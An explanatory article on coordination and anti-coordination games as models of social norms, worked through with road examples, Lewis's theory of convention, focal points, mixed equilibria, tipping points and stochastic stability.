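# Coordination and Anti-Coordination Games as Models of Social Norms

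## Norms as equilibria of simple games

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour, such as keeping to one side of the road or waiting one's turn in a queue. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists model such rules with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They treat a norm as one of several stable outcomes of a situation that people face repeatedly. Much of this work uses two small games, both of which occur on ordinary roads.

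When two drivers meet head-on on a road without markings, they need to make the same choice. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but they block each other if one keeps left and the other right. When two drivers reach a crossroads at the same moment, with no lights or signs, they need to make different choices, with one going and the other waiting. If both wait, they get nowhere, and if both go, they crash.

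### Reading a payoff table

A payoff is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a player. A payoff table has one row for each thing the first player can do and one column for each thing the second can do. Each cell holds two numbers, the first player's payoff and then the second's. The players choose without knowing what the other will choose. For the drivers who meet head-on the table is:

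| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **First driver keeps right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

*Modeling emergence of norms in multi-agent systems by applying tipping points ideas* (2015) uses these payoffs to simulate artificial drivers that have no preference for either side of the road and no authority to tell them which to use.

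An outcome is stable, and is called a Nash equilibrium, if no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is pure if no player leaves their choice to chance. The driving-side game has two pure equilibria, both left and both right. In the top left cell, both drivers keep left and get 1, and a driver who switched alone would get −1. The payoffs are the same in the bottom right cell, where both keep right. In the other two cells, either driver could go from −1 to 1 by switching alone, so those outcomes are not stable.

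The crossroads game needs different numbers:

| | Second driver goes | Second driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 2 |
| **First driver yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the first driver goes and the second yields, the first gets 3 and would get 0 by yielding too, while the second gets 2 and would get −10 by going. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium, as is the outcome with the roles reversed. If both yield, either could do better by going, and if both go, either could do better by yielding, so neither of these outcomes is an equilibrium. The pure equilibria depend only on the order of the payoffs and would be the same if a crash were worth −1,000. The order follows Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, where the drivers choose between slowing down and maintaining speed. Sugden assumes that two drivers who both slow down fare worse than if only one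 had, because they arrive without having settled who has priority.

In the pure equilibria of a coordination game, the players choose the same action, while in those of an anti-coordination game they choose different actions. Terminology varies. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note, calls both kinds coordination games, naming the first "correlative" and the second "complementary". Its example of a complementary game is a couple dancing, where one partner steps forward as the other steps back.

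### What the payoffs leave open

A driver who knows all the payoffs in the driving-side table still does not know which side to take. Keeping right is best if the other driver will keep right, which the other driver will do if they expect the first to keep right, and so on indefinitely. The same argument works for the left. *Modeling emergence of norms* states that classical game theory gives no coherent account of how people would play the game, but that people coordinate in practice by relying on cues from the context.

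A norm can arise when a game has several stable outcomes. People then need a shared expectation about which one will occur, and once they have it, it sustains itself. I keep right because I expect you to, and by doing so I confirm what you expected of me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms, on the game-theoretic account, as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations. Young (1996) notes in *The Economics of Convention* that without such norms, drivers would have to get out and negotiate which side to take whenever two vehicles met.

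A game can have several equilibria without having a norm. In *Social Norms* (Young, 2007), two people can divide a dollar if their demands add up to no more than a dollar, and otherwise get nothing. If one demands 43 cents and the other 57, neither can gain by changing their demand alone, so the split is an equilibrium, but it is peculiar to that pair. An even split is a norm because it is customary in such situations and everyone knows that it is. People also don't always need a norm where one is possible. *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* (Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, 2018) observes that pedestrians who meet on a pavement often work out how to pass each other as they go. A collision on foot is merely awkward, and the paper suggests that strong norms appear only where coordinating afresh at every meeting would be too burdensome or too slow.

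### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate without communicating because one option stands out to all of them. Such an option is called a focal point, and it gives players who cannot talk a shared expectation. Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two had no way to arrange it. Their most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The station is no better a place to meet than a library or a bar, but it is more prominent. Piper's (1988) *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms* quotes Schelling's phrase that the players have "to read the same message in the common situation".

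Schelling's informal trials also suggest roughly how much prominence helps people coordinate. He asked pairs to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched. Heads was the choice of 16 out of 22 players in the first position and 15 out of 22 in the second. Two players drawn at random, one from each position, would match about 58 per cent of the time, which is little better than tossing coins. In another trial, three players had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. ABC was the choice of 9 of 12 players in the first position, 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. Three players drawn at random, one from each position, would all write ABC about 55 per cent of the time, whereas three people choosing orders blindly would agree less than 3 per cent of the time. A prominent option seems to help more when there are more options to choose from.

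A division that stands out helps players agree only if it is the only one that does. Young reports bargaining experiments in which two players had to agree on how to divide some chips before a deadline or lose them all. When every chip was worth the same to both players, most pairs split the chips equally. When the chips were worth more money to one player, and both knew this, an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money both stood out, and disagreements were substantially more frequent.

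At the crossroads, an assignment of which driver goes first has to stand out, rather than a single action. If "go" stands out to both drivers, they crash. The two actions alone do not specify who goes first.

### Lewis's definition of convention

The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling in *Convention* (1969), and his account remains the starting point for most philosophers who write on the subject. A convention, for Lewis, is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and people keep to it because others do. The full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if, whenever the situation comes up:

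1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects all the others to follow it;
3. people have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. so long as no more than one person strays, everyone would rather that nobody did;
5. some rival regularity exists, incompatible with the first, about which people would feel the same way if it were the one in force.

Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards.

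For keeping to the right in the United States, the first two conditions describe the practice and the expectation that sustains it. The third excludes outright conflict, since Lewis has in mind people who broadly want the same result. The fourth is stronger than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that I do not want to deviate myself. Lewis also requires that I do not want others to deviate, and on a two-way road I do not. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary by requiring an alternative that would also have served, such as keeping left. Breathing is not a convention because it has no such alternative, even though everybody breathes and expects others to.

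The definition does not require people to perform the same action. One of Lewis's examples is a dropped telephone call. If both parties ring back, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody rings. In the encyclopedia's version, the one who waits gets 2, the one who pays for the call gets 1, and both get 0 if they fail to connect, so the game has the same pattern of equilibria as the crossroads. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the original caller rang back. Everybody follows this one regularity, although on any given occasion one person dials and the other waits.

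Critics have objected to nearly every clause. Margaret Gilbert challenges the first with the example of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few members still send them. Lewis's final version tolerates occasional exceptions, but a rule that most people ignore would fail that version too. Tyler Burge rejects the requirement that people know of an alternative. He imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members know of no alternative, yet their language is surely conventional. Burge therefore places the arbitrariness in how the practice arose and what could have replaced it, rather than in what people believe.

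Seumas Miller doubts that a convention needs an alternative. He uses a game in which two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag, while anyone who hunts hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and anyone who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hare hunter has no reason to care what the other hunts, so hunting hares fails Lewis's fourth condition and cannot be the alternative that the fifth requires. Hunting stag is therefore not a convention by Lewis's definition either, though Miller thinks it clearly could be one. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argue more moderately that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on such things as how likely a solution was to emerge and how likely it is to last.

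These objections weaken the definition more as an analysis of the word "convention" than as a tool for modeling. According to *Convention for One*, later work in Lewis's tradition has kept the core idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems and correspond to pure Nash equilibria. This idea is enough to model the driving-side game.

### Ullmann-Margalit's three kinds of norm

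Lewis considered one kind of problem. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit extended the approach by sorting norms into three kinds according to the problem they solve.

The first is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both do so than if neither does. Paying income tax and keeping promises are examples in Sunstein (2016), *Where Do Norms Come From?*, a review of the book. Such norms need sanctions because each person is always tempted to break them.

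Coordination problems are easier to solve, because the players' interests coincide or nearly do. Examples include norms of dress, the acceptance of money and which side of the road to drive on. If the problem recurs, a solution that people once found and then repeat becomes a norm. If the problem is new, an authority may have to issue a norm. Ullmann-Margalit holds that social pressure then makes the established solution slightly more attractive, so the norm itself alters the payoffs. Sunstein thinks "slightly" is an understatement where the pressure is heavy.

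Her last kind, norms of partiality, protects an unequal arrangement between two parties. The worse-off party cannot improve its own position by acting alone, but it can narrow the gap by doing something that hurts both, such as going on strike. Norms of property and inheritance keep this arrangement stable, in favour of those who already have more.

The crossroads fits best with the coordination problems, since both drivers want to avoid a crash far more than they want to go first. But it also involves some partiality. The driver who yields gets 2 while the other gets 3, and could equalize their payoffs by refusing to yield, which would leave each with −10. If the same people always had to yield, Ullmann-Margalit's third description would fit their situation fairly well.

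Piper argues that a norm of keeping right does not solve the drivers' problem, because where the norm exists they have no problem left to solve. In Piper's view, prominence would solve it by showing people how to arrive at a choice, and the norm is what remains afterwards. Sunstein similarly wonders whether it would be better to drop the story of how norms emerge and talk about their functions. Both are right that classifying norms by their payoff tables leaves out their history. A payoff table can show that a norm would be stable once people had it, and that others would have been stable too, but explaining how a population comes to have one rather than another requires a separate account.

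### One equilibrium for a whole population

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs act and learn side by side, have tried to supply that account by simulation. They need a definition of a norm that a machine can check. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) defines a norm in the usual way, as a single consistent equilibrium that all the agents follow in a game with several equivalent equilibria. This definition handles Young's 43-cent case. It also means that a private arrangement between two agents is not a norm, and neither is keeping left if only half the population does it.

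Yang and colleagues apply the definition to both coordination games, where agents succeed by matching, and anti-coordination games, where they succeed by differing. In both, agents receive 1 for success and −1 for failure. Their example of an anti-coordination game is an intersection with the rule "yield to the left". In each encounter, they randomly assign one agent to the rows of the payoff table and the other to the columns. A norm for the intersection is therefore a rule about positions, so the same agent sometimes goes and sometimes waits.

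A more recent variant treats expectations as part of the norm. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) defines a norm as a belief that combines a prescription for one's own action with a description of what others do. A norm can withstand natural selection only if each prescribed action is a best response to the behaviour described.

Some philosophers think a norm requires more than a stable pattern of behavior and the expectations that support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cristina Bicchieri holds that people who follow a social norm also believe that others think they ought to follow it. *The Rules We Live By* therefore classifies traffic rules as conventions.

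## How the payoffs separate coordination from anti-coordination

Both road games are symmetric, meaning the two players could trade places without changing the table. Four numbers describe any symmetric game with two actions, A and B. Let *a* be a player's payoff from choosing A against A, *b* the payoff from A against B, *c* from B against A, and *d* from B against B.

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
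|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | *a*, *a* | *b*, *c* |
| **First player chooses B** | *c*, *b* | *d*, *d* |

A player compares *a* with *c* when expecting the other to choose A, and *b* with *d* when expecting B. If *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, the best reply is always to match, and the game is a coordination game. If *a* < *c* and *d* < *b*, the best reply is always to differ, and the game is an anti-coordination game. When drivers choose a side of the road, with A for keeping left, *a* and *d* are 1 while *b* and *c* are −1, so the game is a coordination game. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, with A for going, *a* is −10, *b* is 3, *c* is 2 and *d* is 0, so *a* < *c* and *d* < *b*, and the game is an anti-coordination game.

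If one inequality holds and the other fails, one action is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Players with a dominant action do not need to form expectations about each other, so they have no use for a convention of the kind Lewis described.

*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) notes that anti-coordination games have no standard name, and extends the inequalities to asymmetric games by applying them to each player separately. In these games, one player may want to match while the other wants to differ. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they don't, so one player always gains by switching and there is no pure equilibrium. This cannot happen in a symmetric 2 x 2 game, because both players have the same incentive to match or differ.

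### The mixed equilibrium

Each kind of game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players leave their choices to chance. Suppose the other player chooses A with probability *p*. Choosing A then pays *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and choosing B pays *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. A player will randomize only if these are equal, since otherwise it would be better to take the more profitable action every time. Setting them equal and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

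*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)

If both players choose A with this probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. The denominator is the sum of *a* − *c* and *d* − *b*. Both differences are positive in a coordination game and negative in an anti-coordination game, so *p* lies between 0 and 1 in either case. If one action is dominant, the differences have opposite signs, and the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, or is undefined if the differences sum to zero.

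In the driving-side game, *p* is 1/2. In the crossroads game, it is −3/−15, so each driver goes one time in five. Both drivers then wait in 64 per cent of encounters and crash in 4 per cent. Each averages a payoff of 0.4, much less than the 2 that a driver gets by always yielding to one who always goes. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000, the chance of going would fall to 1 in 335.

The same number, *p*, is also the confidence a player needs before choosing A. In a coordination game, a player should choose A only if the chance that the other will choose it exceeds *p*. Lewis gives an example in which both players get 3 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, while a mismatch gives them both −26 in one case and 0 in the other. The player who risks the −26 by choosing A should do so only if more than 90 per cent confident that the other will choose A too, which matches the formula's result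 of 27/30. Lewis treats the confidence an equilibrium requires as a measure of how hard it is to reach. At the crossroads the rule is reversed because the drivers aim to make different choices, so a driver should go only if the chance that the other will go is below one in five.

In a large population, *p* can also be the share of people who always choose A. Watkins and Smead use it this way in their review of *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), Cailin O'Connor's book on social categories and inequality. In their example, two players who choose the same action get nothing. If they choose different actions, the one who chooses A gets 1 and the other gets 3. If people cannot tell one another apart and tend to imitate whoever does well, a quarter of the population ends up choosing A, as the formula predicts. A coordination game also has such a mixture, but imitation drives the population away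 from it.

With two actions, players who choose at random are as likely to match as to differ. More actions make differing easier, and a crossroads is awkward partly because it offers so few. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) counts *n* pure equilibria when two players must match on one of *n* actions, and *n*(*n* − 1) when they must differ. With five actions, there are 5 equilibria for matching and 20 for differing, and players who choose at random differ four times in five.

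### Where the familiar games belong

Four other games appear throughout the literature on norms. In the stag hunt, the game of the two hunters from Miller's objection, let A be hunting stag. Then *a* is 2, *b* is 0, and *c* and *d* are both 1. Hunting stag is best if the other hunter does so, and hunting hare is best otherwise, so this is a coordination game. Both players do better in the equilibrium where they hunt stag than in the one where they hunt hare.

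The prisoner's dilemma is neither a coordination nor an anti-coordination game. In Lewis's version, two prisoners get −2 each if both keep silent and −8 each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets −1 and the other gets −10. With A for silence, *c* exceeds *a* and *d* exceeds *b*, so confessing is dominant. The mixed-equilibrium formula gives an impossible probability of 2.

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games* gives it payoffs of 5 for driving straight while the other swerves, 4 each if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone and 1 each for a crash. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove, in which two animals each choose whether to fight over a resource or give way.

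A contest is a hawk-dove game only if a fight leaves each side worse off than giving way would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's hawk-dove table doesn't meet this condition. In it, two people contest an item worth 2. Two doves get 1 each, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks also split the item, but their fight halves its value, so they get 1/2 each. Since a dove facing a hawk gets nothing, fighting is better against hawks as well as doves, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

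The battle of the sexes can be classed as either kind of game, depending on how the actions are labelled. Two people want to have dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. In the Encyclopedia's version, each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they don't meet. Both want to choose the same restaurant, and most textbooks present this as a coordination game. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) describes a couple with the same problem, but labels the actions conceding to the partner's choice and sticking to one's own. The couple get 1 each if both concede and 2 each if neither does. If exactly one concedes, they get 3 and 4. With these labels, the two choose different actions in equilibrium, so the game is one of anti-coordination.

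The restaurant game works the same way. If A means going to one's own favourite, then *a* and *d* are 0, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the formula gives *p* = 2/3. The Encyclopedia labels the strategies by restaurant and reaches the same mixed equilibrium, in which each diner goes to their own favourite two times in three.

Leaving out ties, four payoffs can stand in 24 different orders. Since the names A and B are interchangeable, these make 12 distinct symmetric games, the number that *How individuals learn to take turns* takes from the literature. Exactly three of them are anti-coordination games. To see this, let A be the action that pays better when the players differ, so that *b* > *c*. Anti-coordination also requires *b* > *d* and *c* > *a*, which leaves three orders:

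- *b* > *c* > *d* > *a*, the crossroads;
- *b* > *c* > *a* > *d*, the battle of the sexes with the actions "stick to one's own choice" and "concede";
- *b* > *d* > *c* > *a*, chicken.

The crossroads order has a name of its own, the leader game, which Sugden takes from Rapoport.

### Lewis's test

The crossroads and chicken differ only in the order of *c* and *d*. A driver who yields gets *c* if the other driver goes and *d* if the other yields too, so the order depends on what a yielding driver wants the other to do. The two inequalities that define anti-coordination don't compare *c* with *d*, because no player chooses between them.

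Lewis made such preferences central to his account. He defines a coordination equilibrium as a combination of actions in which no player would have been better off if any one player, themselves or another, had acted differently. When one player chooses A and the other B, a change by one of them leads either to both choosing A, which gives each player *a*, or to both choosing B, which gives each player *d*. The equilibrium meets Lewis's definition if *b* and *c* are both at least as large as *a* and *d*.

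At the crossroads the players get 3 and 2. If either driver alone had acted differently, both would have got 0 or −10, so the equilibrium passes. The driver who yields would rather be the one who goes, but for that both drivers would have to change, and the test allows only one to. In chicken the players get 5 and 2. If the driver who went straight had also swerved, the other would have got 4 instead of 2, so chicken fails. The prisoner's dilemma also fails, because each confessor would have been better off if the other had kept silent.

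In the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which both hunt stag easily passes the test. The equilibrium in which both hunt hares passes only on a tie, because neither hunter would gain or lose if the other went after stag. Miller points out that it is nonetheless not a convention by Lewis's definition. If hares are scarce, so that each hunter would do better if the other went after stag, the hare equilibrium also fails the test.

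| Game | Action A | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Kind | Mixed chance of A | Lewis's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving side | Keep left | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Coordination | 1/2 | Passes |
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Coordination | 1/2 | Passes, hares on a tie |
| Battle of the sexes | Go to own favourite | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Anti-coordination in these labels | 2/3 | Passes |
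| Crossroads | Go | −10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Anti-coordination | 1/5 | Passes |
| Chicken | Drive straight | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Anti-coordination | 1/2 | Fails |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep silent | −2 | −10 | −1 | −8 | Neither | None | Fails |

Some authors build Lewis's test into the definition of anti-coordination. *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (2020) requires both payoffs from differing to exceed both payoffs from matching, which admits the crossroads and excludes chicken. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) requires only that differing be the best reply, and gives chicken as its example. The broader usage is more convenient here, because the two games have the same pattern of equilibria and a real junction can easily change from one to the other. If two drivers who both yielded could settle who goes first with a wave and get 2.5 each, the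 crossroads would become a game of chicken, because the best reply would still be to differ but a driver who yielded alone would wish the other had yielded too.

Drivers at the crossroads have no reason to want the driver with priority to hesitate, but in chicken the player who yields wants the other to back down, and so has a reason to bluff or threaten. Lewis's requirement that common interest predominate means that the players' payoffs differ much less from each other within an outcome than they do from one outcome to another. At the crossroads, the largest difference in payoffs is 1 within a cell of the table and 13 between cells. In chicken, the corresponding figures are 3 and 4.

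According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis, Marmor, Miller, Sugden and Vanderschraaf all reject Lewis's test, which requires a convention to be a coordination equilibrium. Sugden gives the example of a property convention in which everyone fights for what they already possess and gives way over what they don't. Nobody gains by acting otherwise, but each person would be happier if others gave way more often. It would be strange to deny that the practice is a convention for that reason. Lewis's test is more useful for finding out how much conflict a convention contains than for deciding whether something is a convention.

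### Swapping the labels

The restaurant game changed from coordination to anti-coordination when the actions got new names. The same thing works in general. Take any anti-coordination game and exchange the names of the second player's two actions, leaving the first player's names and all the payoffs alone. The columns of the table then change places:

| | Second player chooses new A (old B) | Second player chooses new B (old A) |
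|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | *b*, *c* | *a*, *a* |
| **First player chooses B** | *d*, *d* | *c*, *b* |

Swapping the names of the second player's two actions turns an anti-coordination game, in which *b* > *d* and *c* > *a*, into a coordination game. If the second player chooses new A (the old B), the first gets *b* from A and *d* from B, and so prefers A. If the second chooses new B, the first gets *a* from A and *c* from B, and so prefers B. When the first chooses A, the second gets *c* from new A and *a* from new B, and so prefers new A. When the first chooses B, the second gets *d* from new A and *b* from new B, and so prefers new B. Each player therefore does best by choosing the action with the same name as the other's. In a coordination game all these preferences are reversed, so the same swap produces an anti-coordination game.

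At the crossroads, the new names could be "treat the first driver as having priority" and "treat the second driver as having priority". If both drivers follow the first rule, the first driver goes and gets 3, while the second yields and gets 2. If both follow the second rule, the payoffs are reversed. If they follow different rules, they either crash or both sit still.

Lewis uses this argument to dismiss the distinction between doing the same thing and doing different things as "spurious". For his cut-off telephone call, he replaces "call back" with "call back if and only if one is the original caller", and "wait" with "call back if and only if one is not the original caller". The two parties now succeed by following the same rule. Lewis answers the objection that the old way of describing the actions is more natural with "And so what if it is?" *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space,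 and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) treats the mathematics similarly, putting the stag hunt, chicken and the battle of the sexes into a single class.

Whether the driving-side game is a coordination or an anti-coordination game depends on how the actions are described. Suppose two cars meet on a north-south road and both keep right. The northbound car is on the east side and the southbound car is on the west side. If the actions were "take the east side" and "take the west side", the drivers would have to choose different actions to avoid a collision, so this would be an anti-coordination game. Lewis lists driving lanes as a case where a description that makes everyone's action the same is "perhaps" contrived.

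### Knowing who is who

Lewis is right about the payoffs, but the labels matter to anyone who has to act on them. A driver can keep to their own right knowing only that the other driver is coming the other way. Two drivers who have agreed that the first driver has priority still need to know which of them is the first driver, and they crash if both think they are. The swap therefore turns the crossroads into a coordination game only for players who already agree on which of them is which.

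The new table also shows that players must know which role they have. According to *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013), relabelling a symmetric game produces an equivalent game that may no longer look symmetric. At the crossroads, if both drivers treat the first driver as having priority, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 2, so players can't tell their own payoff without knowing which driver they are. Lewis's simplest telephone table doesn't show this requirement, because it gives both parties 1 if they reconnect and stays symmetric after the swap, but each party must still remember who placed the call.

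*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* reaches the same conclusion for games with more actions. Players who are alike cannot coordinate on different actions unless they can use their names or some other cue to tell themselves apart. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, extends the point to whole populations. A group without categories such as gender cannot reach an arrangement in which one category always takes one role and the other category takes the other.

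With more than two people, relabelling the actions may not turn anti-coordination into coordination, even when everyone's identity is known. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, study networks in which each person has to use the same action with all their neighbours. If the network divides into two groups, with links only between the groups, swapping the action labels in one group turns anti-coordination into coordination for everybody. Most networks do not divide that way. For example, three people who are all linked to one another cannot all choose different actions when there are only two, however the actions are labelled.

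Whether a game is one of coordination or anti-coordination affects how hard it is to find a good arrangement. Deligkas and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the choices with the highest total payoff in any coordination network. For anti-coordination networks the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In symmetric games, the difference depends on whether *a* + *d* is larger or smaller than *b* + *c*, which determines the sign of the denominator in the mixed-equilibrium formula. However, finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in both kinds of network, and people may get by with an arrangement that is far from the best.

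### Classifying a convention

These results suggest a short test. An analyst first describes the actions in words that each person could apply without knowing which party they are, such as "keep to your own right" or "go first", and then asks what a person would want to do for each action the other might take. If they would always want to match, the convention solves a coordination game. If they would always want to differ, it solves an anti-coordination game, and there must be something both parties can use to tell themselves apart. If they would want to take the same action whatever the other did, the game is neither. The convention contains a conflict like the one in chicken if either party would gain if the other alone had acted differently.

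| Convention | Actions | Best reply | Kind | What tells the parties apart | Would either gain if the other alone had acted differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Speak English or Welsh | Match | Coordination | Nothing needed | No |
| Greetings | Shake hands or bow | Match | Coordination | Nothing needed | No |
| Cut-off telephone call | Call back or wait | Differ | Anti-coordination | Who placed the call | No |
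| Doorways | Go through or hold back | Differ | Anti-coordination | Who is coming out, or who is nearer | No, if hesitating delays both |
| Queues | Step up to the counter or wait | Differ | Anti-coordination | Who arrived first | No, unless the person waiting could slip in |

The entries depend on the payoffs, which can change with circumstances. At a doorway, people may prefer to hold back out of politeness, in which case the person who goes through makes the small sacrifice. Each person's best reply is still to do the opposite of the other, since two people who both say "after you" remain outside. In a queue, if the person at the front dithers and nobody else moves, everyone loses time. If the next person can take the place instead, they gain from the dithering, and the queue begins to resemble chicken.

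In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) lists other everyday problems that people solve without noticing, including how to pass in a corridor, whose turn it is to wash the dishes and who gets a parking space. Passing in a corridor is a coordination game if the choices are each person's own left and right. Competing for a parking space is closer to chicken, because the driver who gives way would have preferred the other to do so.

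Lewis and Davis disagree about whether dress is a coordination problem. Lewis says it is, because a guest would be embarrassed to arrive in a tuxedo when everyone else had come as a clown. Davis replies that people don't usually care how others dress. They may have different occasions in mind, since what others wear matters a good deal at a formal party but hardly at all in the street on an ordinary afternoon.

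## How a population settles on one side of the road

Two strangers who play the driving-side game once can rely only on which side seems more prominent, but people who play it every day can also learn from experience. Suppose drivers meet at random and favour whichever side has worked better lately. If 55 per cent of them keep right, keeping right earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 per meeting on average, and keeping left earns −0.1. Some of those on the left notice this and change sides, which makes keeping left even worse for the rest. Even if only one in ten of the remaining left-side drivers changes in each round, their share of the population falls from 45 per cent to about 5 per cent in twenty rounds. If 55 per cent had started on the left, everyone would have ended up on the left instead.

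*Unit 5*, a course script from the Cultural Evolution Society, simulates this process with agents that copy one another. Each agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and the better the other is doing, the more likely the first is to copy the other's norm. When matching brings no benefit, the shares of the two norms change at random, and either norm can take a very long time to disappear. With any benefit, the more common norm almost always takes over.

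### The tipping point

The larger group wins on the road because the two sides are equally good. If one convention is better, a minority using it can win. Suppose two people get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If a share *p* of the population uses A, choosing A yields 2*p* on average and choosing B yields 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* = 1/3, which matches the mixed-equilibrium formula.

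| Share using A | Average payoff from A | Average payoff from B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 | A dies out |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.7 | A dies out |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 | A spreads |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | A spreads |

The tipping point is one third of the population using A. Below it, people abandon A even though everyone would be twice as well off if they all used it. When everyone uses B, each person gets 1, and anyone who switched to A alone would get 0. Young remarks that norms grow out of historical accident and precedent rather than anyone's choice, and that an inefficient norm is very hard to dislodge once people expect it.

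The course script has a second simulation with the same tipping point. People who use the better norm get a bonus of 1 if their partner uses it too, and lose 0.5 if not. They also give their partner a benefit, whichever norm the partner follows. The better norm took over every time it started with 40 per cent of the population, and almost never when it started with 30 per cent or less. The size of the benefit to partners made no difference, because people receive it whether or not they adopt the norm, so a norm that greatly benefits a society can still die out.

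Contact with outsiders can help a better norm spread in a group where few people follow it at first. The script divides the population into two groups, with the better norm starting at 60 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other. Agents interact only within their own group but occasionally observe someone from the other. When 1 per cent of observations were of the other group, the second group kept the worse norm, but at 2 per cent the better one spread through it.

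A population can also settle on a behaviour that most of its members dislike. In *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014) simulated a society in which 80 per cent preferred one behaviour and 20 per cent another. The minority's behaviour became the norm when 90 per cent of the minority, but only 25 per cent of the majority, began by acting on their preferences. This meant that 78 per cent of the population already behaved as the minority preferred at the start.

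### Risk dominance

A convention is payoff-dominant if everyone does better under it than under the alternative. It is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In a symmetric game with two actions, A is risk-dominant if *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*, or equivalently if its tipping point is below one half. In the game above, A is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

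In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium can differ from the risk-dominant one. In a version that Bokrantz uses in an essay on Young's work, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is payoff-dominant, but against a partner who is equally likely to do either, it yields 2 on average, while hunting hare yields 2.5. Hunting hare is therefore risk-dominant, and stag hunting spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already hunt stag.

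Young gives an economic example in which two commodities compete to serve as money. Each has some value as jewellery, plus a value in exchange if the other person also accepts it. Suppose the first is worth 5 in exchange and 1 as jewellery, and the second 2 in exchange and 3 as jewellery. Each person gets 6 if everyone uses the first and 5 if everyone uses the second. But the second is risk-dominant, meaning it is safer to hold when nobody knows what others will accept. The risk-dominant commodity is the one with the larger sum of exchange value and twice jewellery value, which is 7 for the first and 8 for the second.

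### Adaptive play

If people always made the best reply to what others were doing, any convention would last forever. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studies what happens when they sometimes make mistakes. In his model, called adaptive play, different people play the same game over and over. Each player knows only some of what earlier players did and chooses the best reply to that, apart from an occasional mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time in the long run at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

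The reason is that leaving A takes more mistakes than leaving B. Suppose players look at a random sample of ten recent choices in the game where matching on A pays 2 and matching on B pays 1. If everyone uses B, a player will switch to A only after seeing at least four A's, so at least four people must err at around the same time. If everyone uses A, a player must see at least seven B's before switching. With one mistake in every hundred choices, four particular mistakes have a chance of about 1 in 100 million, and seven have a chance of 1 in 100 trillion. Leaving B is therefore roughly a million times more likely than leaving A. In Bokrantz's stag hunt, leaving hare takes seven mistakes and leaving stag takes only four, so the population spends most of its time hunting hare.

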